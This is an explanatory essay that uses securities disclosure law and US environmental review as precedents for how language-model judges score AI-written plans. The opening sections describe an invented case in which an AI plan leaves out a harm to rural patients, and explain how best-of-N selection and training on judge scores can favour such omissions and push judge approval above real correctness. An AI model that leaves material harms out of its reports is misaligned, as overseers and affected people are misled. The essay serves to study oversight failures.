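# Disclosure duties in securities law and environmental review as precedents for AI plans

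## Why a proposer's own description of a plan leaves things out

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell whoever decides on a proposal the facts that count against it. US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the risks to potential buyers. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a US federal agency that plans a major action, such as approving a pipeline, to study and report the damage the action could do to the environment. Lawmakers in both fields had to deal with the fact that the party who knows most about what could go wrong is usually the least willing to mention it.

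The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also write plans of action, and researchers have begun to use a second language model to score those plans. That puts the AI system that writes the plan in the position of the company or the agency. A *proposer* is whoever seeks approval for a plan and writes its description. An AI system need not want anything in the human sense to be one. If its developers train it or pick its outputs by score, the process favors descriptions that score well, much as ambition leads a company to describe its plans favorably.

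A proposer's description of a plan becomes unreliable when the proposer wants approval, knows more than the reader, and writes the only account the reader gets. Readers could fill the gaps if they already knew the facts, or check the description if they had a second source.

In an invented case, a regional health authority asks an AI system to cut hospital waiting times and gives it the staffing and opening hours of every clinic. The system proposes merging two clinics. Its plan explains how pooled staff and a single booking list would shorten the queue, and every sentence in it is true. But the clinic that would close is the only one of the two that opens at night, and the plan doesn't mention the 1,200 rural patients who would lose night care. A second language model judges the plan clear and feasible and gives it a high score.

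### False statements, half-truths and pure omissions

The hospital plan could have misled its reader in other ways. A promise that every patient would keep access to night care would have been a false statement, and anyone with the opening hours could have refuted it. An announcement of longer daytime hours for the patients of both clinics, with nothing more about hours, would have been a half-truth, meaning a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a needed qualification. The actual plan doesn't mention opening hours. This is a pure omission, meaning silence on a subject when nothing gives that silence a particular meaning.

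These terms follow the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a ruling on what a company had left out of its filings. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents only that he had dessert is a half-truth, and telling them nothing is a pure omission. The Court also gave an example of a half-truth from contract law, in which a seller mentions two new roads that may run near his land but not a possible third that would cut through it. A lot of money can depend on the distinction, because the antifraud rule at issue in the case covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

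The distinction also matters because a half-truth can hint at what is missing to a judge who has only the text. Someone who reads about longer daytime hours may well wonder about the nights. With a pure omission, the judge has to think of night care unaided, and then has to think of a different missing subject for the next plan.

Whoever designs the disclosure form also has some control over which omissions count as mere silence. Suppose the health authority's form had a line headed "services withdrawn" and the AI system left it blank. Readers would take the blank to mean roughly "none", so the proposer could no longer claim to have merely been silent.

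### What a language-model judge reads

A *language-model judge* is a language model that reads a text, here a plan, and scores or approves it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that such judges are appealing because human judgement does not scale and older automatic metrics miss nuances of meaning. Developers use these judges to compare systems, to filter synthetic training data, and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model adjusts its behaviour towards whatever scores well.

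The simplest kind of judge reads the text once and returns a verdict. You et al. call it a passive observer, since it goes by how correct an answer looks and gathers no evidence. They contrast it with agentic judges, which can run code, search documents or query the state of a system. An agentic judge could in principle look up the clinics' opening hours, but only if it had access to them and something prompted it to check.

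A working example of the passive kind dates from September 2026. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, wanted to know how good an agent's plan was apart from how well the agent carried it out. They gave their plan-quality judge three things: the user's goal, the list of available tools and the written plan. They withheld the execution on purpose, so that hindsight could not colour the score. The judge marks each plan from 0 to 3 on six criteria:

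- whether it covers all important parts of the goal
- whether it picks suitable tools
- whether the tools can do what the plan asks of them
- whether the steps are clear and in a sensible order
- whether it uses information already supplied
- whether it is efficient

None of the six criteria concerns harm to anyone. Under the goal coverage criterion, the judge checks for missing subtasks, but only against the goal, which in the hospital case is shorter waits. A more considerate draft that added a night transport service for the 1,200 patients might even lose marks, because the goal does not call for that step and the judge is instructed to look for unnecessary ones. This is only a reading of the prompt, and a capable model might raise night care even though nothing in the instructions would lead it to do so.

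It would be unfair to treat this as a defect in the study, because Oota and colleagues built the judge for research on standard benchmarks. They report its plan scores for ALFWorld, a simulated household with no bystanders, where an agent might heat a tomato and put it in the bin. Even there, the scores were a poor guide to success. Across planning methods and models, the correlation between a plan's score and the agent's success on the same task never exceeded 0.181 in absolute value. With the model DeepSeek-V4, plans of one type averaged 2.84 out of 3 and led to success 64% of the time, while plans of another type averaged 2.53 and led to success 91% of the time. The correlations may be weak partly because most average scores are near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. The agent also got several attempts per task with the second type of plan, which improves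 its chance of success but not the plan's score. Even so, anyone who approved plans based on these scores would have learned very little about whether the agent would succeed.

*Harness Handbook* (2026) describes a different design, for judging plans to change a piece of software. Before it sees any plan, the judge reads the request and the original source code and writes its own answer key, including a list of easily missed pitfalls. It then scores each plan against the key, which a proposer cannot shape by leaving something out. This works because the source code is a single, complete record that the judge can read for itself. A health authority would have to assemble a comparable record before its judge could do the same.

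### How selection among drafts favours silence

The hospital plan can come about without bad faith or carelessness. A language model produces different text each time it runs, so a developer can ask for many drafts and keep the one that scores best. Engineers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts.

Suppose nine in ten of an AI system's drafts mention the loss of night care. With one draft, the authority has a 10% chance of getting a plan that omits the loss. With 16 drafts, the chance that at least one omits it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. If the judge takes off marks for a stated harm and the drafts are otherwise equally good, a draft that omits the loss wins whenever there is one. Real drafts differ in other ways too, so the chance that the winning draft omits it would fall between 10% and 81%, depending on how heavily the judge marks down bad news. The loss can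 go unmentioned without anyone deciding to hide it, because the developer keeps the draft that scores best.

The argument assumes that a judge marks a plan down for mentioning a harm, which could be false. If the judge rewarded candour, selection would favour plans that disclosed harms. Selection reliably amplifies whatever the judge responds to, and Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's approval can diverge from actual correctness. A small language model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then judged them without seeing the tests that would settle whether they worked. Zhou ran those tests separately. For a single program, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. For the best of 16 by the judge's score, the excess was 0.588. Approval rose from roughly 47% to 88%, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose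 only from 27% to 29%. A judge 4.7 times larger still showed an excess of 0.378.

Zhou also derives a limit on the damage. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the rate at which the judge accepts wrong ones, and *m* the rate at which it rejects right ones. The judge's pass rate is then *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, and subtracting *a* gives the excess:

excess = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a* *m*

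Since *f* cannot be more than 1, the excess cannot be more than 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are actually wrong. For plans, the limit would be the share of selected drafts that conceal a *material* harm, meaning one important enough to the reader's decision that the proposer must disclose it. If every draft mentioned night care, selection could not produce a plan that left it out.

Extending Zhou's results to omitted harms is an inference, because Zhou tested faulty programs and mathematical answers. There is some reason to expect omissions to be harder to catch, since a better judge could find a program's fault by reading the program, but the plan never mentions the 1,200 patients. Zhou's attempted remedy also suggests this. When the larger judge had to commit to its own solution before using the candidate, its excess fell from 0.378 to 0.227. The same rule made the smallest judge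 slightly worse, from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Similarly, working out its own answer first would not help a judge that does not know about the night clinic.

Selection by a judge can also improve answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two language-model judges picked the best of several answers to open-ended questions, and a separate, larger model graded the picks. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with 40. Some of the gains could come from qualities that the judges and the grader both overrate, but that is unlikely to explain all of them. Selection probably improves whatever the judge can see. It would give the hospital plan clearer steps and better tool choices too, which would make the draft without the night clinic more convincing.

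When developers train a model on the judge's scores, the effect can outlast a single choice. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or to abstain. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on that judge's scores then declined to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. When the researchers blocked the reply "I don't know", it got 94% right. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. Trivia questions are very different from clinic mergers, and a refusal is visible in a way that an omission is not. Still, the result is direct evidence that a judge's scoring can teach a model to withhold a whole category of answers it could give correctly.

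### Two documents with the same problem

A prospectus is the document through which a company offers shares or other securities to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, describes it in *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) as the legal offering or "selling" document. In it, companies must describe their business, finances, management and risk factors. The SEC says this lets investors, rather than the government, judge whether to buy. An environmental impact statement (EIS) is the report a US agency must write before a major action that significantly affects the environment. It is the fullest of the three levels of review in the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guide *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process*. The two documents are comparable because in each the proposer must set out the case against its own proposal, for readers who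 depend heavily on what it writes.

Neither a prospectus nor an environmental impact statement (EIS) is a neutral report. In *A Beginner's Guide to Reading and Understanding a Prospectus*, the Maryland Attorney General tells investors that a prospectus is an important sales tool, and that the company may later produce it as evidence that they had all the important facts. In environmental review, the proposer's influence starts earlier, before an EIS is written. The depth of the review depends on how significant the expected impacts are, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. In the official flow chart, *The NEPA Process* (2026) from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, a finding of no significant impact ends the process without an EIS. Length doesn't guarantee completeness either, because an EIS contains only what the agency put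 in it. The average final EIS is 661 pages long according to the EPA, which has proposed a cap of 150 for most of its own. Recent statutes and a Supreme Court ruling have also narrowed environmental review, as Guillén (2026) reports in *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*.

The hospital plan is like a prospectus in that it goes to a separate reader who can reject it. But an investor who overlooks a risk loses her own money, so she has a reason to read suspiciously, while the judge that scores the plan loses nothing. The people who lose night care have no part in the decision, much like the neighbours of a new road in an environmental review.

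### What the evidence can establish

Statutes and court rulings are part of the evidence on whether rules made for securities disclosures and environmental reviews would work on AI plans. They establish what a proposer had to disclose and who could hold it to account. They are poor evidence of what proposers actually disclosed, because an omission that nobody discovers never reaches a court.

Economic theory predicts what a self-interested proposer would disclose, given assumptions about what readers know and how they interpret silence. It can explain why a rule should work, but its predictions may fail if real readers are less astute than it assumes. Laboratory experiments test those assumptions on people. The experimenter knows exactly what each participant withheld, which almost nobody knows about a real company, but the choices are artificial and the stakes are small.

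Studies of company filings, and studies that compare environmental forecasts with what later happened, examine real proposers who had money or projects at risk. They can show how a document changed after a rule changed, but they are less able to show why a proposer left something out. If an environmental impact statement failed to predict a fall in the water table, the agency may have hidden the risk or may not have foreseen it, and the document would read the same either way.

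Experiments on language models come closest to the hospital case. A researcher can delete one fact from a plan, leave the rest unchanged and see whether a model's score for it changes, then repeat the test a thousand times. But developers replace their models within months, and a failure found in one model may not occur in its successor. The test plans also tend to be short and invented, like the clinic merger, and affect no real patients.

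## Statutes and rulings on what a prospectus must disclose

English courts first dealt with misleading share offers through the law of fraud, which made a director's liability depend on what he had believed. *Derry v Peek* (1889) showed the weakness of this approach. A tramway company in Plymouth had issued a prospectus claiming the right to run its trams by steam instead of horses. Parliament had allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. The directors assumed the Board would consent, but it refused for most of the line, and the company went into liquidation. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares because of the claim, sued the directors and lost. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a false statement was fraudulent only if the speaker knew it was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. The directors were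 not liable because they had believed the claim, however little they had checked it.

After that ruling, a director who didn't look into a claim was safer than one who did. Parliament reversed this the following year with the Directors Liability Act 1890. A buyer who lost money through an untrue statement in a prospectus no longer had to prove what the directors believed. The directors had to compensate the buyer unless they could prove they had believed the statement on reasonable grounds. But the Act dealt with untrue statements, and a prospectus can mislead without containing one.

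Lord Kylsant, chairman of the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, went to prison over a 1928 prospectus whose statements were true but misleading. The prospectus invited the public to lend the company £2 million. It listed the dividends the company had paid since 1911 and gave its average annual balance over the past ten years, which would have covered the interest on the new loan more than five times. But the ten years had begun in a shipping boom, and the company had traded at a loss from 1921 to 1927. It had kept up its dividends by drawing on hidden reserves from the good years.

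A hypothetical company that makes £2 million a year for three years and then loses £100,000 a year for seven has an average profit of £530,000 a year. That average hides the seven years of losses, which a lender needs to see to judge whether the company can pay next year's interest.

In July 1931 a jury convicted Kylsant of publishing a prospectus that he knew to be false in a material particular, and he received a twelve-month sentence. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction later that year in *R v Kylsant* because the prospectus's true statements together gave a false picture of the company's current position. The same jury acquitted him over annual accounts that had also drawn on the hidden reserves. The prosecution succeeded on the prospectus because it could point to particular sentences and show what they left out, and it would have had far less to prosecute if the prospectus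 had not mentioned past profits.

### The three grounds of Section 11

The US Congress drew on the British legislation when it wrote the *Securities Act of 1933*, and went further in dealing with omissions. Section 7 of the Act covers what a company must put in its registration statement, the filing that includes the prospectus. The SEC sets out most of the details in its Regulation S-K rules. Item 105 requires the company to disclose the material factors that make the investment risky, and Item 303 requires it to disclose known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. Lawyers would call this *itemised disclosure*, a fixed list of subjects that the company must address, as opposed to a general duty not to mislead.

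Section 11 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, allows a buyer of the securities to sue if the registration statement

- contained an untrue statement of a material fact,
- omitted a material fact that the law required it to state, or
- omitted a material fact necessary to make its other statements not misleading.

The untrue claim about steam trams would fall under the first ground and the Royal Mail's averages under the third. Neither case has a counterpart to the second ground, which makes a company liable for what it leaves out even if every sentence it wrote is accurate and complete.

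But the second ground depends on the list. If the health authority's form had no line for withdrawn services, none of the three grounds would cover the hospital plan.

Buyers suing under Section 11 don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. They usually don't have to show that they relied on the registration statement either. The exception is for those who buy after the company has published earnings covering at least a year from the statement's effective date, and even they can prove reliance without having read it. A buyer who already knew about the omission can't recover. Courts judge the registration statement as of the day it took effect, so later events don't make an accurate statement defective.

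Section 12(a)(2) covers people who sell securities by means of a prospectus or a conversation. It lists untrue statements and misleading omissions, but not the omission of a required fact. That ground applies only to the registration statement, so a company can be liable for leaving out a required item, while a salesperson who stays silent in a meeting can be liable under Section 12(a)(2) only if the silence makes something they said misleading.

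The Supreme Court limited Section 11 further in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). When the messaging company Slack listed its shares on the stock market, registered and unregistered shares went on sale together, and buyers couldn't tell which kind they had. The Court held that a buyer can sue under Section 11 only over shares issued under the registration statement in question. A buyer who can't trace her shares to that statement has no claim, even if she read it and lost money.

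### Who is liable, and the due diligence defence

Section 11 makes the company liable, along with all its directors and the officers who signed the registration statement. Outside the company, accountants, engineers and appraisers are liable for the parts they certified. Every underwriter is also liable. An underwriter is a bank that buys the securities from the company to resell them or helps to sell them. Underwriters and auditors are *gatekeepers*, third parties who vouch for a disclosure and can be held liable for it. Investors often know little about a new company but recognise the bank that is selling its shares.

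The company's own liability is nearly strict, meaning that neither honesty nor care is a defence. It can still argue that the fact was immaterial, that the buyer knew it, or that the losses had another cause. Other defendants, such as directors and gatekeepers, can escape liability by proving *due diligence*, meaning that they made a reasonable investigation. The U.S. Code sets the standard of reasonableness as that of a prudent man managing his own property.

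How much a director or underwriter must have investigated a passage depends on whether an expert certified it. If no expert did, the director or underwriter must have investigated it and had reasonable grounds to believe that it was true and complete. If an expert did, as with audited accounts, they don't have to investigate and need only have had no reasonable ground to think that it was wrong. The expert must have investigated the part he certified.

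*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) shows how courts apply the defence. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in May 1961 and sought protection from its creditors in October 1962. Its registration statement put unfilled orders at about $6.9 million, but the federal court in New York found that the true figure was about $2.4 million. The statement also did not disclose that customers were falling behind on their payments and that BarChris had begun to run some of the alleys itself.

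None of the defendants could show due diligence for everything he was responsible for. Two of the founders had little schooling and may not have understood the document, but they had signed it. A director who had joined the board a month before the bonds went on sale relied on what his colleagues told him, which excused him for the audited accounts but not for the rest. The underwriters' lawyers asked management sensible questions but did almost nothing to check the answers against the company's records. The auditors had a written programme for reviewing events since the last accounts, but they gave the review to an employee who wasn't yet a certified accountant. He spent about 20 hours on it and accepted the answers he got.

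So good questions and a good checklist were not enough. A judge that only reads a plan is in a worse position than the BarChris underwriters, who could have asked for the contracts.

A later case concerned whether one gatekeeper could rely on another. Banks had underwritten about $17 billion of bonds for the telecoms company WorldCom, whose accounts turned out to be false. The banks argued that auditors had certified the accounts, but in 2004 the federal court in New York refused to dismiss the case against them on that basis. WorldCom had reported strikingly lower costs relative to revenue than its nearest competitors, and a jury could find that this should have made the banks suspicious. The banks could have noticed the difference without access to WorldCom's books, because the competitors' figures were public.

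### What a buyer can recover

Section 11 damages start from the price the buyer paid, up to the price at which the company offered the security to the public. A buyer who still holds the shares subtracts their value when the suit began. Suppose a company sells 10 million shares at $20 and each is worth $12 when the buyers sue. If all of them still hold their shares, the damages are

10,000,000 × ($20 − $12) = $80 million

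The defendant can reduce this sum by proving that other causes account for part of the fall. If it proves that an industry-wide slump caused $3 of the $8 fall, the damages are 10,000,000 × $5, or $50 million. The defendant bears the burden of proof, so if nobody can separate the effect of the omission from the effect of the slump, it pays for both.

A buyer who sold at $15 before the suit would recover $5 a share. A buyer who sold at $14 after the suit began but before judgment would recover $6. If he waited and sold at $9, he would recover only $8, so he gains nothing by waiting for a further fall. A buyer who paid $26 on the stock market would also have his loss measured from $20.

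The defendants are generally jointly liable, so a buyer can collect the full amount from any of them. An underwriter normally owes no more than the total price of the securities it distributed. A bank that sold 2 million of the shares at $20 each would owe at most $40 million. Since 1995, an outside director who didn't know about the misstatement has owed only the part of the damages that reflects his responsibility.

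These sums compensate buyers without adding a penalty. If a company gained $80 million by hiding a problem and had an even chance of being caught, it would expect to pay back only $40 million. This calculation leaves out legal costs, lost reputation and action by the SEC. It also leaves out the liability of directors and banks, which may be the stronger deterrent because they risk their own money for a gain that goes mostly to the company. Deadlines also protect the company, because buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the omission or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering.

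### When a fact is material

All three grounds apply only to *material* facts. The leading definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over a shareholder vote to approve the sale of TSC's assets to National Industries, which had already bought 34% of TSC's shares. A shareholder complained that the documents sent to voters left out facts about National's influence over the TSC board. An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would disclose everything. In a July 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, SEC chair Paul Atkins quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning against burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

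The Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. A fact that every newspaper has already reported may therefore add nothing to the mix, though it could be decisive for a reader who has only the prospectus.

Events that may never happen are harder to classify. In 1977 and 1978 Basic Inc. held merger talks with Combustion Engineering and repeatedly denied it. On November 6, 1978, the company was still claiming to know of no development that could explain the rise in its share price (Los Angeles Times, 1988). On December 19 its board approved a sale at $46 a share. The investors who sued had sold their shares between the first denial, in October 1977, and the halt in trading in December 1978. The trial judge ruled against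 them, partly on the ground that the talks had been immaterial, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988).

The Supreme Court held that merger talks can be material before the two sides agree on price and structure, rejecting a rule some courts had applied. Courts must weigh the probability that an event will occur against its magnitude for the company. In the passage reprinted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the Court lists board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations as indications of probability. It lists the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price as indications of magnitude.

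Suppose a company worth $500 million faces a lawsuit with a 10% chance of costing it $200 million. The expected loss is 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million, or 4% of the company's value. The company also faces a 90% chance of a $1 million fine, for an expected loss of $0.9 million, or about 0.2% of its value. The lawsuit is much more likely to be material than the fine, even though the loss from it is less probable.

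Courts don't apply a fixed cut-off to the product of probability and magnitude. NYU Law's chapter *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* points out that the Court never set a threshold for materiality, such as $1 million or $10 million. SEC staff warned in 1999 against assuming that any accounting error below 5% is immaterial. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court likewise refused to rule that reports of harm from a drug are immaterial unless they are statistically significant. The multiplication can also mislead. A 1% chance of losing the whole $500 million has the same expected cost as a certain repair bill of $5 million, but most investors would be much more anxious to hear about the first.

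The NYU chapter also raises the problem of hindsight, since juries estimate the probability after the event has happened. If the company loses the lawsuit and a jury decides that the chance of losing had looked like 40%, the expected loss rises from $20 million to $80 million, and an omission that had been debatable now looks clearly wrong.

Securities law judges materiality by what matters to an investor's decision, and Atkins argues that information must at least help to evaluate financial returns to be material. On that view, the harm to the 1,200 patients who lose night care would be material only if it could cost the company money, for example through a lawsuit. A proposer could therefore comply in full without mentioning a serious harm to outsiders. An environmental impact statement, by contrast, covers effects on people who have no stake in the project.

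### Opinions and forecasts

Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong.

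The opinion could still mislead by omitting facts about its basis. Investors assume that a company has looked into a legal question before giving a view on it. If Omnicare had never consulted a lawyer, had gone against its lawyers' advice, or knew that the government took the opposite view, stating only its belief could mislead them. The Court did not require a company to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. Reasonable people know that opinions involve weighing conflicting evidence, so a company might not need to mention a single junior lawyer's doubts. An omission is misleading if the omitted facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume about how the company formed its opinion.

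By the same reasoning, if the hospital plan had stated a belief that patient care would not suffer, that statement would be misleading if the AI system had compared only daytime appointments without disclosing that. The actual plan gave no opinion on patient care, so it could not have omitted the basis for one.

In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which investors cannot win damages over a forecast that fails. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about important factors that could make the outcome differ from the forecast. It is also protected if investors cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false. Because either condition is enough, several courts have concluded that adequate warnings protect a company even if it knew the forecast was false.

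Much then depends on whether the warning is "meaningful". A company that forecasts 20% growth might warn that a single customer accounts for 35% of its sales and could leave. A warning that "actual results may differ" is *boilerplate*. It would fit almost any forecast, so the reader learns little from it. Courts generally refuse to treat boilerplate as meaningful, but the company doesn't have to predict the particular event that makes the forecast wrong.

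The safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, when investors have the least history to go by. Companies going public have to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine, under which sufficiently specific warnings can protect them from liability for a forecast.

A warning about future risks does not excuse a company from disclosing past events. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, although it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue on the theory that presenting the risk as hypothetical was misleading. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue.

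### Silence under Rule 10b-5(b)

Most statements by companies are not part of a registration statement. Investors who sue over these statements usually do so under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's general rule against deception in buying or selling securities. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make the "statements made" misleading. The investor must also show that the company intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless.

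The *Macquarie* case, which supplied the definitions of half-truth and pure omission, arose because a company left out something that Item 303 may have required it to disclose. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. According to Public Justice's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, which presents the investors' side, this oil took up 40% of the company's storage volume. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a regulation that would cap sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the regulation in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

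An appeals court let the investors sue under Rule 10b-5(b) based only on the missing Item 303 disclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a duty to disclose something does not by itself make silence about it a misleading statement. The rule refers to "statements made", so an investor must identify a statement and show how the omission made it misleading. The Court contrasted this with Section 11, where Congress expressly created liability for leaving out a required fact.

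| What the company did | Section 11 (registration statements) | Rule 10b-5(b) (buying and selling generally) |
|---|---|---|
| Made a false statement of material fact | Liable | Liable if it acted with intent or recklessly |
| Told a half-truth | Liable | Liable if it acted with intent or recklessly |
| Kept silent on a material fact that a rule requires | Liable | Not liable |
| Kept silent on a fact that no rule requires | Not liable | Not liable |

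The investors objected that the decision would give "broad immunity" to companies that fraudulently leave out information the law requires. They had a point, because the decision can give companies a reason to say nothing. Suppose one company mentions the fuel regulation but plays down its effect, while another doesn't mention it. Investors can sue the first for a half-truth but have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b) against the second, which told them less.

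The Court replied that investors can still sue when an omission makes another statement misleading, and that the SEC can punish breaches of its own rules, including Item 303, even when no statement is misleading. This reading of the rule is hard to fault. A long filing also usually includes statements related to the missing fact. If a company describes its storage business in detail, for example, investors could argue that the omission made some of those statements misleading.

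The reply is less reassuring in practice, because the SEC has to choose its cases and investors who lost money cannot make it act. Bloomberg Government's *Moab Decision Is Securities Fraud Defendants' Surprising Boon* (2025) reports that commentators at first expected the ruling to eliminate only one type of claim, but that it has since helped defendants much more broadly. The article comments on recent dismissals without counting cases, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

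A general duty of honesty modelled on Rule 10b-5(b) would not cover the omission in the hospital plan, because the plan contains no statement about night care that the missing fact could correct.

### What the SEC changed and proposed in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has begun to loosen several parts of this system. Its most definite step concerns shareholder lawsuits. Morgan Lewis's *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025) reports that the commissioners voted 3–1 in September 2025 to stop treating mandatory arbitration clauses as an obstacle to a public offering. These clauses require shareholders to bring claims before a private arbitrator instead of a court.

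The SEC had leverage because it could refuse a company's request to choose when its registration statement took effect. A statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, but a company can postpone that date and then ask the SEC to declare the statement effective on a day the company chooses. According to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition And Disclosure Reform*, the SEC had informally refused such requests when a company's founding documents contained an arbitration clause. Under the SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025), SEC staff now consider whether the company has adequately disclosed the clause and no longer count the clause's presence against the request.

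The Securities Act voids any agreement by which a buyer waives compliance with the Act. The SEC concluded from Supreme Court decisions of 1987 and 1989 that this provision protects the duties companies owe to buyers, not the right to go to court. It also relied on a 2013 competition law decision in which the Court enforced an arbitration clause even though pursuing a single claim would cost more than the claimant could recover.

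In the worked example, an investor with 100 of the $20 shares has lost $800, too little to pay for a lawyer and expert witnesses. In a class action, where one lawsuit covers everyone in the same position, the claims add up to $80 million. The SEC acknowledged that the clauses could deter or prevent some investors from suing. Section 11 would still apply to companies with such clauses, but fewer people would have a reason to sue under it.

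State law may limit the effect. The SEC noted that a recent Delaware amendment may prohibit such arbitration clauses. The Mondaq article states without qualification that Delaware has prohibited them for federal securities claims. Cadwalader's *"DExit" And Disclosures* (2026) reports that Atkins has encouraged Texas, which competes with Delaware for companies, to consider allowing the clauses.

The SEC is also reconsidering the list of required items. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins announced a comprehensive review in January 2026 and complained that the rules elicit much plainly immaterial information. In his July speech he favourably described a "materiality overlay", a general clause that would let a company omit any listed item it considers immaterial.

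On paper, an overlay would change little about Section 11, whose second ground already covers only material facts. But it would change what a reader can infer from a missing answer. If a company must address an item, a missing answer means either that it had nothing to report or that it broke the rule. With the overlay, a missing answer could also mean that the company had something to report but decided investors wouldn't care. Atkins defends the overlay by arguing that no list of items can suit every company, and that a useful item may become useless as business changes.

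Two formal proposals would shorten the list of required disclosures. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) would withdraw climate disclosure requirements that the agency put on hold in 2024. A proposal of 13 November 2026 on executive pay would raise the threshold for reporting an executive's perks from $10,000 to $150,000, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements*.

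Atkins has offered ideas but no draft rule for risk factors, the section of a filing that lists what could go wrong. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes two ideas he put forward in February 2026. Companies or the SEC could publish common hazards, such as natural disasters, in a shared repository outside the annual reports. Alternatively, a new safe harbour could provide that failing to disclose the effects of a widely publicised event is not a material omission if the event is reasonably likely to affect most companies.

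Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce supports a safe harbour of this kind because it would reduce the burden of disclosure. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objects that when a risk is common to many companies, investors most need to know how exposed each one is and what it plans to do. This objection is strong. For example, investors may know about a war without knowing that a company's sole supplier is in the war zone. A safe harbour that covered the supplier as well as the war would let the company withhold that fact, which investors couldn't find elsewhere.

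Companies might not use the freedom. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that most kept publishing extensive risk disclosures after a 2020 amendment intended to reduce them, because long lists help them defend lawsuits. Fewer lawsuits would weaken that motive, but the SEC has done less to reduce them than Atkins's speeches suggest. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published on 23 November, reports that the Commission has yet to propose meaningful changes to securities litigation.

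## Statutes and rulings on environmental impact statements

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on January 1, 1970. Section 102(2)(C), a single paragraph, created the environmental impact statement (EIS). The requirement can cover private projects that need a federal permit, such as a company's pipeline, as well as the government's own projects, such as a federal dam.

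The paragraph contains its own itemised list. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) sets out the current version, under which the agency must address

- the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the action,
- the reasonably foreseeable adverse effects that it cannot avoid,
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including the harm that doing nothing might cause,
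- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity, and
- any irreversible commitment of resources.

The second and fifth items explicitly require an agency to disclose bad news. An agency that omitted either would break the law, much as a company does when it omits a required item from a registration statement. Congress added the words "reasonably foreseeable" in 2023. The original text required disclosure of "any adverse environmental effects which cannot be avoided".

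The agency is in a stranger position than a company selling shares, because it both writes the statement and then makes the decision. When a private developer wants the permit, the agency also depends on the developer for much of its information. Members of the public can read the statement and object, but they can't reject the project.

### How Calvert Cliffs made the duty enforceable

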